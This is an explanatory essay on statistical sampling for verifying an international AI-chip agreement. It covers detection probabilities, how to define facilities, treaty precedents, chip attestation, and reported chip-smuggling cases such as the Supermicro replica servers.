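# Two-stage and stratified sampling of AI data centers and the chips inside them

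## Why check a sample of AI chips instead of all of them?

Two-stage sampling is a way to inspect a large number of items spread across many sites. Inspectors choose some of the sites at random, then check a random sample of the items at each one. Survey statisticians have long used this method, for example by sampling schools and then pupils within them. Researchers who study how states might verify an agreement on artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because a country with a large AI industry may have millions of specialised chips spread over a hundred data centers. No agreement in force provides for inspections of AI data centers, so the case for any particular design rests mostly on statistics and the record of arms control.

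### What there is to count

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the enormous number of multiplications needed to train and run an AI model. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. Accelerators sit on boards inside servers, and the servers are mounted in a rack, a steel cabinet with its own power supply and cooling. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators. Each chip normally has a unique serial number from its maker, so an inspector can match the chip in a given slot to one line on a list. An AI data center is the building, or group of neighbouring buildings, that houses these racks, though it can be hard to tell where one site ends and the next begins.

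The list is the state's declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what one might contain. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. Under the draft, a state would register every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days after that. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available and the connections between them. The state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. Without that rule, a state could explain any gap an inspector found by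 saying the missing chips had been thrown away.

The declaration is the sampling frame, the list from which inspectors draw their sample. They cannot select a building that is missing from the list, however many checks they carry out.

The best public data on AI data centers as a whole comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that finds them through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its late-2026 figures cover 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.475 million H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would match its performance. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million, and the fifth-largest site has about 769,000. A chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one H100e, so an inspector may have far fewer physical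 chips to count.

Those 99 sites are only part of the total. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 megawatts, which are easier to overlook, could add up to a significant amount. A sampling frame built from the database would probably leave out about half of the target, and the exact share would be unknown, so a usable frame has to come from the states themselves.

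### Three hundred checks

Suppose a hypothetical country declares 100 sites and 4 million chips. Five large sites hold 400,000 chips each, fifteen medium ones hold 80,000 each and eighty small ones hold 10,000 each. Its treaty allows inspectors 20 visits a year, and 40,000 chips, 1 percent of the total, are not at their declared sites.

Counting every chip would be possible but slow. At one minute per chip, which is a guess and may be too low, the job would take about 67,000 hours. A hundred inspectors would need four months, and in that time a state could move chips from a building they had finished to one they had not yet reached. A full count would also bring foreign inspectors to every rack in the country.

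A random check costs far less. Let d be the share of chips missing, and let inspectors draw m serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see each chip. One draw lands on a chip that is present with probability 1 − d. All m draws land on present chips with probability (1 − d)^m. The detection probability, meaning the chance of finding at least one missing chip, is whatever remains:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^m

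If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 100 checks have a 63 percent chance of detecting the loss, 300 have a 95 percent chance and 459 have a 99 percent chance. The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by the missing share, so a 10 percent loss takes about 30 checks and a loss of one chip in a thousand takes about 3,000.

The formula is approximate because it lets the same chip come up twice. Inspectors who never check a chip twice would use the hypergeometric formula instead. With N chips declared and D of them missing, it reads

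P = 1 − C(N − D, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The correction hardly matters unless the stock is tiny. With 1 percent missing, 300 checks succeed with probability 95.1 percent in a stock of 4 million, 95.3 percent in a stock of 10,000 and 97.2 percent in a stock of 1,000. Stock size almost drops out of the calculation, and this is the main attraction of sampling. A country with ten times as many chips does not need ten times as many inspectors.

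If inspectors look for the loss of a fixed percentage of chips, the number of chips that percentage represents grows with the stock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about hidden clusters of around 5,000 chips. Such a cluster would draw some 6 megawatts if it used H100s, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably conceal it. With progress in distributed training, which splits one training run across distant sites, twenty such clusters might do the work of a single 100,000-chip center. In the example country, a 1 percent loss would be enough chips for eight clusters. For a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 5,000 chips out of 4 million, inspectors would need about 2,400 checks, eight times as many as for a 1 percent loss. The number of missing chips that would be worrying also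 tends to shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability about threefold a year. If the treaty's tolerance shrank at the same pace, the number of checks would have to triple every year.

### Why the buildings matter

The formula holds only if every serial number in the country has the same chance of selection on every draw, and inspectors then visit every site where a selected chip is located. In the example country, the treaty allows 20 visits, but 300 serial numbers drawn from the national list would, on average, be spread across about 62 sites: all five large ones, nearly all the medium ones and about 42 of the small ones.

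So inspectors have to choose buildings before they choose chips. Suppose they draw 20 of the 100 sites with equal probability and check 15 chips at each. They still make 300 checks, but how likely those checks are to detect the loss now depends on where the missing chips came from. Three patterns, each with 40,000 chips missing, show the difference. In the spread pattern, every site is missing 1 percent of its chips. In the single-site pattern, one large site is missing 10 percent and the other sites are missing none. In the emptied-sites pattern, four small sites are missing all their chips.

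| Pattern | 300 chips from the national list (about 62 sites) | 20 random sites, 15 chips at each | 20 random sites, every chip checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: 1 percent gone from every site | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Single site: 10 percent gone from one large site | 95% | 16% | 20% |
| Emptied sites: four small sites empty | 95% | 60% | 60% |

In the single-site row, inspectors have a 20/100 chance of visiting the site with missing chips. Once there, 15 checks find a 10 percent loss with probability 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 percent, so the overall chance of detection is 16 percent. Checking all 400,000 chips at the site would make detection certain once inspectors were there, but it wouldn't make them more likely to visit, so the overall chance can't exceed 20 percent. For the four emptied sites, a single check is enough to expose the loss at any one of them, so detection depends on whether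 at least one is among the 20 drawn, which happens 60 percent of the time.

The chance of catching a loss confined to one site is the chance of visiting the site multiplied by the chance of noticing the loss once inside. Checking more chips at each visited site raises only the second chance. The one-stage formula combines the two, and a state that knew inspectors relied on it would take its chips from one site. A two-stage design sets the two chances separately. It can do much better than the results in the table because inspectors can make a site with 400,000 chips more likely to be visited than a site with 10,000.

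### How far can sampling carry verification?

Opinions differ on how far AI agreements can rely on random checks, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is among the more optimistic. Belfield proposes a register that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder answer for a missing chip. Auditors would check random entries and visit suppliers and data centers in person. They would not need to see everything, because a data center able to train a leading model needs a great many chips: "Random auditing would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion." The arithmetic supports this if the missing chips are spread thinly over the country, but not if they all come from one building and auditors make a single round of 20 equal-chance visits. Belfield does not say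 how probable detection would be, and grants that the proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced far enough, since the argument relies on violations being large and concentrated.

Scher and Thiergart also propose random checks. Countries would report their data centers and keep a register, and inspectors would confirm that a random sample of the expected chips was present. If visits were too infrequent to catch a state moving chips and using them between inspections, the sites would also need security cameras and perimeter controls. Scher and Thiergart don't specify how frequent visits would need to be.

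The MIRI draft, of which Scher is also an author, would have states accept "continuous on-site verification" of how declared chips are used, instead of occasional visits. The means could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and re-running declared computations. Part of the disagreement with Belfield is about what needs to be verified. Sampling can establish that a chip was in its rack on the day of an inspection, but not what it computed the month before. This matters because the draft's central rule is a ban on large training runs. Continuous presence seems unnecessary for a treaty that only limits how many chips a state has or where it keeps them. If a treaty restricts how chips are used, sampling can at most support other methods, for instance by confirming that the chips under the cameras are the ones on the register.

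The draft would also bar states from keeping AI chips in so many places that monitoring all of them became infeasible, and the technical body could order them to consolidate further. With few enough sites, inspectors could be at every one and would not need the first stage of sampling, which selects sites. The drawbacks are a permanent foreign presence at each site and a lot of relocation for the owners of small clusters.

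The sampling described so far covers only declared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of accounting for the use of known data centers from that of showing that nobody has hidden data centers or a scattered collection of chips. Random visits to declared sites don't help with the second task. Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable for that task than searching for secret buildings, because small clusters are easy to hide, most data centers contain no AI chips, and fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the advanced ones. They would still do some of both. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100e, roughly the size of the example country's small sites, but are unsure about sites of 1,000 H100e. If the register used as the sampling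 frame starts with factory output and sales records, a state that leaves a building off its declaration still has to explain where the chips went.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from negotiating such details. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named two American aims, a channel for notifying each other of risks and an exchange of norms for testing large models (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*). Neither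 aim involves declaring or counting chips. Afterwards, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

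## What counts as one facility?

Before inspectors can draw 20 sites out of 100, the two sides have to agree on what the 100 sites are. Survey statisticians call the units they draw first primary sampling units, and in an inspection of AI chips these are the facilities. Their boundaries have to be final before the draw because a facility's chance of a visit depends on how many facilities are on the list and how many chips each one holds, so nobody can calculate it while the list is still changing. If inspectors settled a facility's boundaries after drawing it, the inspected state would already know where they were going and could argue that the hall next door was a separate site.

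### Candidates for the unit

A building is the most obvious choice, since it has walls, doors and a roof visible in satellite images. But large AI sites consist of many buildings that share power and staff, and a truck can move a rack between them in minutes. A fenced campus includes all of them, and inspectors who watch its gates can tell whether chips are leaving. However, a campus may house several companies. Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centers, describes planned gigawatt campuses as groups of very large facilities whose tenants can share costly equipment such as substations and fibre links.

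A cloud region is larger still. It is a group of sites in one part of a country that a cloud company sells to customers as a single location. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026) describes Google's cluster as four campuses in three counties. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks such clusters as single AI supercomputers because fast links let a company spread one training run across several campuses. The region is therefore a sensible unit for estimating how large a model someone could train, but a poor one for checking whether the chips are in their racks, since an inspection team can be at only one campus at a time.

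Treating all of an operator's sites in a country as one facility has the advantage that one company keeps one set of books. After drawing a company, though, inspectors would need another draw among its sites to decide which to visit.

The smallest unit that could count as one facility is the cage, a partitioned area of a shared hall where a colocation tenant installs its own servers. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling. A cage works well for accounting because the tenant has the key and the inventory, but it is a weak boundary because a technician can wheel a server from one cage to another.

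### New Albany, Ohio

In its database, Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run AI hardware. It sets no hard limit on distance, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 kilometres. The buildings need not share a network, and the database does not distinguish a campus from a single building.

New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, is a hard case for any definition of a facility. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta's Prometheus site there is a mix of weatherproof tents, conventional halls and colocation buildings, some of which belong to the landlords QTS and Vantage. It runs the full length of a business park. Epoch AI lists 27 buildings, six of which it expects to open only in 2028, and treats them all as one data center. Data Center Map's directory page, *Meta Prometheus Campus*, lists eight.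 According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby while looking for one part of Prometheus. Google's main site is across the road.

Epoch AI's rule handles this well for a database. Meta's scattered buildings make one entry because Meta owns the chips in all of them, and the neighbours' sites stay separate. The rule also makes growth easy to record. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Prometheus grew from two working buildings to ten and from 87,000 to 536,000 H100e. A list of sites needed only an updated size for one entry, whereas a list of buildings would have needed eight new entries.

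The rule of thumb leaves too much open to be used for inspections. The word "or" in "hardware owner or facility operator" lets one building belong to two sites. A QTS building full of Meta's chips could be grouped with Meta's tents because Meta owns the chips, or with any nearby QTS building because QTS operates both. Its chips would have two chances of selection if both companies listed them, and none if each left them to the other to list. The rule also doesn't settle whether three sites in a row, 8 kilometres apart, make up one facility or more, since the outer two are 16 kilometres from each other.

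Ownership can also change without any equipment moving. If a company sold half the chips at a site to a finance firm and leased them back, one site could count as two. Outsiders often can't tell who owns what. In the field guide to its database, Epoch AI gives a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for 71, and warns that the chip owner is not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility. A state's declaration would have to name the chip owner, the user, and the facility's owner and operator.

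### What splitting and merging do to the odds

Suppose inspectors in the example country make a site with twice the chips twice as likely to get a visit, and visit the largest sites every year. These include all five large sites, with 400,000 chips each. If the state removes 40,000 chips from one of them, 44 random checks there will detect the loss with 99 percent probability.

If the state instead lists that site as eight buildings of 50,000 chips each and takes all 40,000 from one building, no building is large enough for a guaranteed visit. Each has a one-in-three chance of a visit in any year, so the chance of detection falls to 33 percent, however many chips inspectors check there. Inspectors would still visit an average of between two and three of the eight buildings a year, which would leave fewer visits for other sites and lower a medium site's chance of a visit from 60 to 53 percent.

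This comparison assumes that a visit to the undivided site gives inspectors access to all eight buildings. If the treaty let them enter only one building per visit, and they picked it at random, they would reach the right one in one year out of eight. Listing the eight buildings separately would then work better.

Merging sites has the opposite effect. Suppose the state groups its eighty small sites into ten regions, each with eight sites and 80,000 chips. Each region has a 60 percent chance of selection, compared with 7.5 percent for each small site before. Inspectors benefit only if they visit all eight sites in each region they draw, which means visiting about 62 sites a year instead of 20. If they have time for only one site per region, each small site's chance is again 7.5 percent (60 percent divided by eight). The state also learns that inspectors are in the region before they reach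 the site.

Whether a state benefits from splitting or merging facilities depends on how the treaty sets the number of visits. If the number is fixed, a state benefits from splitting. The *Protocol on Inspection* to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, obliged each state to accept visits equal to a percentage of its declared entries. Under that rule, the number of visits rises when a state splits facilities and falls when it merges them. The table compares 20 fixed visits with a quota of 20 percent of entries.

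| How the state lists its sites | Entries | Visits a year | Chance of a visit to a given building at a large site | Chance of a visit to a given small site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per site | 100 | 20 (either rule) | 100% | 7.5% |
| Each large site split into eight | 135 | 20 (fixed) | 25% | 5% |
| Each large site split into eight | 135 | 27 (20 percent) | 34% | 7% |
| Small sites merged in groups of eight | 30 | 20 (fixed) | 100% | 60% |
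| Small sites merged in groups of eight | 30 | 6 (20 percent) | 60% | 12% |

The figures for merged sites assume that inspectors visit all eight places. If they visit only one, the 12 percent in the last row becomes 1.5 percent. In that row, the state also gains because merging small sites cuts its visits from 20 to 6, and the large sites lose their guaranteed yearly visit although their entries are unchanged. The percentage rule also does little to counter splitting, since seven extra visits raise a building's chance only from 25 to 34 percent. Tying the number of visits to declared chips would remove the incentive to merge, because the country has 4 million chips however the state groups them into facilities.

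Time limits make merging even more attractive. The European treaty gave a team at most 48 hours at a declared site. If eight small data centers counted as one site, a team would have at most six hours for each on average, including travel between them.

### Rules that keep a boundary in place

Four rules would remove most of what a state could gain by redrawing the list of facilities. Each facility has one inventory. A single decision by the state opens the whole facility to inspectors. The declaration fixes the facility's boundary. Once inspectors select a facility, no chip may move within it, into it or out of it until they have finished. No inspectorate has applied these rules to AI chips, but older arms control agreements contain a version of each.

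The closest model for the inventory is the accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its accounting unit is the material balance area, a zone where the agency can determine how much material enters or leaves in each transfer and how much is present at a stocktaking. A facility, by contrast, is a reactor, a fuel plant, a store, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Effective kilograms adjust weight for the type of material and its enrichment. One plant can contain several balance areas. The agency can combine areas at separate sites only if it determines that this is consistent with its verification needs. Under a similar rule, a state that wanted to count eight small data centers as one unit would first have to persuade the inspectorate.

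The IAEA also allows a catch-all area for many small holdings, which would suit a chip agreement that tolerated scattered clusters. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by banning concentrations above 16 H100e outside monitored facilities.

A separate inventory for each facility also makes it harder for a state to explain away a missing chip by claiming it is at another site. Under the European treaty, escorts had to give the temporary location of any absent equipment, and inspectors could go there next if the absent items came to more than 15 percent of the declared number.

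The access rule needs some test of who controls a place. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* to the Chemical Weapons Convention uses operational control. It defines a plant site as a local group of one or more plants under one operational control, with common services such as utilities and warehouses. A plant is a relatively self-contained building or area, and a unit is the set of equipment that makes or uses a chemical. A data center's campus, building and cluster would correspond well to these three levels. Control is also a better test than ownership of the chips, because selling the chips on paper doesn't change who operates the site.

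Where several companies run gates side by side, the European treaty's approach to shared military bases is more useful. It distinguished the declared site, meaning everything inside a natural or man-made outer boundary plus associated land, from the object of verification, which was typically one regiment or brigade with its equipment. Inspectors named the site before travelling and the object only after arriving, within half an hour of receiving a diagram. They could then go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged exclusively to another object. If some of the chosen regiment's tanks were in such an area, the escorts had to give access to those tanks too.

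In New Albany, the business park could be the declared site and each company's chips an object, so the state would not know on the day inspectors travelled whether they would inspect Meta or Amazon. The state would have to require QTS and Vantage to open their buildings on the same notice as Meta. Governments do not casually reorganise regiments, but a company can set up a subsidiary in days, so an agreement would have to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one operator.

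The most detailed precedent for fixed boundaries is the *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Each side gave the other scale diagrams of its sites, with boundaries that followed roads, fences or railway tracks where possible. A state that enlarged a site had only to give notice and send a new diagram within 72 hours. A state that shrank a site had only to give notice if it had demolished the buildings in the area being removed. If it had merely stopped using them for missiles, it had to explain how it would alter them so that no missile could fit inside or through the doors. The two sides then had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the area being removed.

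The asymmetry suits AI data centers, but the test of size does not, because chips are small enough to fit through any door. An equivalent might be to remove the hall's power and cooling, which would prevent chips from running there but not from being stored there. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, checking a facility's design, to make sure there are no hidden rooms inside the boundary.

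The freeze matters most when the parts of a facility are close together. Serial numbers prevent a state from replacing missing chips with others from next door, but it could still bring back the missing chips if they were nearby. Under the European treaty, inspectors could take up to nine hours to arrive after naming a site, which is enough time to return several racks from a neighbouring hall. New START restricted movement at a site before inspectors arrived, but it did not count the roads between the site's separate parts as part of the site, and containers on those roads were exempt until they reached it. This gap was tolerable for missiles because they are hard to hide on a road. A rack of chips fits in an ordinary truck, so a freeze on a facility with several separate parts would also have to cover the roads between them.

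Someone also has to enforce the freeze before inspectors arrive. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, citing an earlier START treaty. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. That works for a campus with a few gates, but a site like Prometheus, spread along a business park among other companies' buildings, would need cameras at the doors of each building. Its operator would have to accept delayed repairs and deliveries during a visit, though the chips could keep computing.

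## What can inspectors establish inside one data center?

A large site in the example country holds 400,000 chips, enough to fill about 5,556 racks of 72. A visiting team cannot read every serial number, so it draws a second sample of racks, servers or single chips inside the building. The calculations so far have assumed that an inspector who asks for a missing chip always notices that it is missing, but a recent smuggling case gives good reason to doubt this.

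### From the rack map to the chip

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, already conducts end-use checks, in which its agents visit foreign buyers to see whether exported goods are where they should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how BIS, or private auditors it accredits, could carry out these checks in a data center.

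Before the visit, the company sends a rack map, its shipping and receiving logs, an inventory with serial numbers, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, test whether the equipment works, and check the stickers for signs of tampering. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, then file a report that lists each discrepancy and the explanation for it.

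A treaty could use the same steps, but their order would matter more, because a state has more time and money to prepare than a smuggler. The state has to hand over the rack map before inspectors reveal their selections. Otherwise, it could map each selected serial number to a place where it had a convincing chip to show. Inspectors then draw racks, and then chips within them, by a method that neither side can predict. They should announce each rack only when they are ready to walk to it, since a technician may need only minutes to move a sticker.

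An inspector at the rack can read serial numbers in several ways. The easiest is to look at the sticker on the outside of a server, but that identifies the server, not the chips inside. US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Opening the server reveals the chips but requires shutting it down. Management software can list the serial numbers in seconds, but the operator controls that software and could program it to return any number.

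The best evidence that a chip is genuine is a signature from the chip itself. Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. In a process called attestation, the inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's records. A replica has no key, so it cannot produce the signature. Attestation proves that a genuine chip signed the number, but not that the chip is in the room, since a server could forward the number to a chip in another country. Inspectors would have to cut the server off from outside networks first. The chip also needs power, so inspectors who find servers in boxes would have to unpack some and plug them in.

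Some mismatches will be innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year for hardware faults. At that rate, a register 90 days out of date, the longest gap allowed under the MIRI draft, would be wrong about one chip in 900. Three hundred checks in an honest country would have a 28 percent chance of turning up at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch should lead to an inquiry before anyone alleges a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip stays on the register until the technical body certifies its destruction, so the operator ought to be able to produce it. Inspectors should record the chip as missing until the operator does.

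### From list to floor and from floor to list

Inspectors can check chips against the declaration in two directions. In a list-to-floor check, they draw a serial number from the declaration and ask to see that chip. In a floor-to-list check, they pick a random place in the hall, read the serial number of whatever is there and look it up in the declaration. Accountants auditing a warehouse do both, using the first to check that the recorded goods exist and the second to check that the records are complete.

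Checks from list to floor can find diversion, meaning declared chips that have left, but not undeclared chips. Suppose a small site holds all 10,000 chips it declared plus 2,000 it did not. Every check from list to floor would pass. But one chip in six on the floor is undeclared, so 17 random checks from floor to list would find at least one of them with 95 percent probability. Inspectors can only pick places they know about, though, so they would miss chips in a locked room that is missing from the floor plan.

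In November 2026, Bloomberg worked from floor to list with a single rack, tracing Nvidia GB300 servers from a Chinese data center back to the server maker Gigabyte Technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). The article linked the data center to Alice Huang, chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips.

A larger dispute concerns the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed is recorded as importing and the number found in its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes both figures from a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025. According to customs records, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip most often used as an AI accelerator) since 2023. Nvidia's staff had visited its sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about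 86,000 GPUs.

The gap of 50,000 GPUs is a difference between two counts, and nobody has publicly established where those GPUs are. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", but it declined to say whether the warehouse stock closed the gap, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's report. Megaspeed denies the allegations. BIS agents and Singaporean officials made an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but the joint statement disclosing it did not give the result (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed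 Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Inspectors who catalogue every chip on the floor cannot detect a missing one unless they compare the catalogue with a list of the chips that should be there. Picking a few chips from the list and looking for them on the floor would have been more informative. If 50,000 of the 136,000 GPUs were gone, ten serial numbers drawn at random from the imports would have included at least one missing GPU with 99 percent probability. If Megaspeed had produced all ten, it would have been hard to keep suspecting a loss that large.

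Such a test needs a list of serial numbers, and US export rules do not guarantee one. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records cover cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centers in a special pre-approval scheme have to keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. Sales records can also miss chips that arrive through other channels. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date in 2025 when Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A treaty register would therefore need customs data as well as the chipmakers' accounts.

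### Single chips or whole racks

Inspectors who have time to read 288 chips at a large site could read one chip in each of 288 racks, or every chip in four racks. With the second plan, they would walk far less and open far fewer racks, but how well it detects missing chips depends on how those chips were removed.

Suppose the site is missing about 5,550 chips, close to the size of the hidden clusters that worried Scher and Thiergart. The state could have taken either 77 complete racks or one chip from every rack. The table gives the detection probability for three ways of allocating 288 checks. The middle row uses the fact that an NVL72 rack holds its chips in trays of four.

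| Chips that inspectors read | 77 whole racks gone | One chip gone from every rack |
|---|---|---|
| One chip in each of 288 racks | 98% | 98% |
| One tray of four in each of 72 racks | 63% | 98% |
| All 72 chips in each of 4 racks | 5% | 100% |

Chips in one rack tend to arrive and leave together, so once an inspector has found one, checking the other 71 adds little information. Spreading the checks over many racks is far better than reading whole racks if a state removes complete racks, and nearly as good if it takes one chip from each. Taking one chip from each would mean opening 5,556 racks and leaving every one a chip short. Removing complete racks is easier, and smugglers appear to prefer it. The Wall Street Journal claims to have traced 32 GB200 racks, containing 2,300 chips, to China through an Indonesian company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims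 to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

Inspectors could also count the racks. If each takes five seconds, which is a guess, one person with the rack map could walk past all 5,556 and note every empty position in under eight hours. A state that expected this would put something in place of the racks it removed.

### Replicas in a warehouse

US prosecutors say that smugglers did much the same with servers. In March 2026 they charged three men linked to the American server maker Supermicro: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction in 2024 and 2025, and that Chinese customers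 received servers worth at least $510 million within a few weeks in the spring of 2025 alone.

To satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the purchasing company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some were placed in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants used some of the same replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, while a surveillance camera recorded them.

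*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce visit to December 2025. According to the article, the indictment also accuses Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it seem that the buyer had enough data center space for its purchases. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to have their escorts' names and credentials in advance.

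Most of this remains allegation. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea establishes that he helped divert servers to China, but it does not settle the charges against Liaw and Chang. The Justice Department's account does not give the result of the Commerce inspection, so it is unclear whether the replicas fooled the government's inspectors.

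### When a check accepts a fake

Let f be the probability that a check accepts a fake as a real chip, and suppose that a fake stands in for every missing chip. One random check lands on a fake with probability d, the missing share, and exposes it with probability 1 − f. The chance that one check exposes a missing chip therefore falls from d to d(1 − f), and the detection probability after m checks is

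P ≈ 1 − (1 − d(1 − f))^m

With 1 percent of the chips missing, 300 perfect checks succeed 95 percent of the time. That falls to 78 percent if f is 0.5 and to 26 percent if f is 0.9. Inspectors can make up for a moderate f by making more checks, and an f of 0.5 only doubles the number they need. When f is 1, the chance of success is zero however many checks they make. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, d was 1, and one check able to tell a replica from a server would have exposed the scheme. If the stickers were well placed, an inspector who relied on them could have read every one and found nothing.

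Even this formula overstates how well weak checks detect fakes, because it assumes inspectors have an independent chance of noticing each one. A forger probably makes all the fakes in the same way, so an inspector who accepts the first will tend to accept the rest. If there is a 50 percent chance that all the fakes are good enough to pass, the detection probability cannot exceed 50 percent, whether inspectors read 300 stickers or 300,000.

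Inspectors therefore gain more from improving some checks than from adding poor ones. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers to screen chips and attesting powered-on chips to confirm the results. This works against good fakes only if inspectors randomly choose which chips to attest, because attesting only those with suspicious stickers would miss replicas with convincing ones. The 44 random checks that expose a 10 percent loss at a large site would still do so if inspectors attested all 44 chips, even if the fakes had convincing stickers.

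The same calculation applies to video inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe auditors directing a staff member to carry a camera through the hall and perform unscripted actions, such as holding up a code. They rate this below a physical visit, partly because AI could generate the video. A video check with an f of 0.5 is worth roughly half as much as a perfect check in person, so it could still be worthwhile if it costs a tenth as much. But a state that can fake one video can probably fake them all, so adding more video checks may not help.

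### Asking for the chip by post

Avellar and Grunewald's other proposal does not require routine site visits. BIS would keep a central register of chips and their owners and draw serial numbers from it at random. The owner of each selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip against the records and return it. A late or missing chip, or one that showed signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a site inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where they think the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

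These random return requests skip the first stage of sampling. Every chip on the register has the same chance of selection, so the number of buildings the missing ones came from makes no difference. If the state could not retrieve the missing chips in time, 300 return requests would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the loss of 40,000 chips from one large site, compared with 16 percent for the 20 equal-chance visits. The inspectorate would keep all 20 visits for other purposes, and no foreigner would enter a hall. Staff at the receiving office could also examine each chip for as long as they liked and power it up in their own equipment, which should bring f close to zero.

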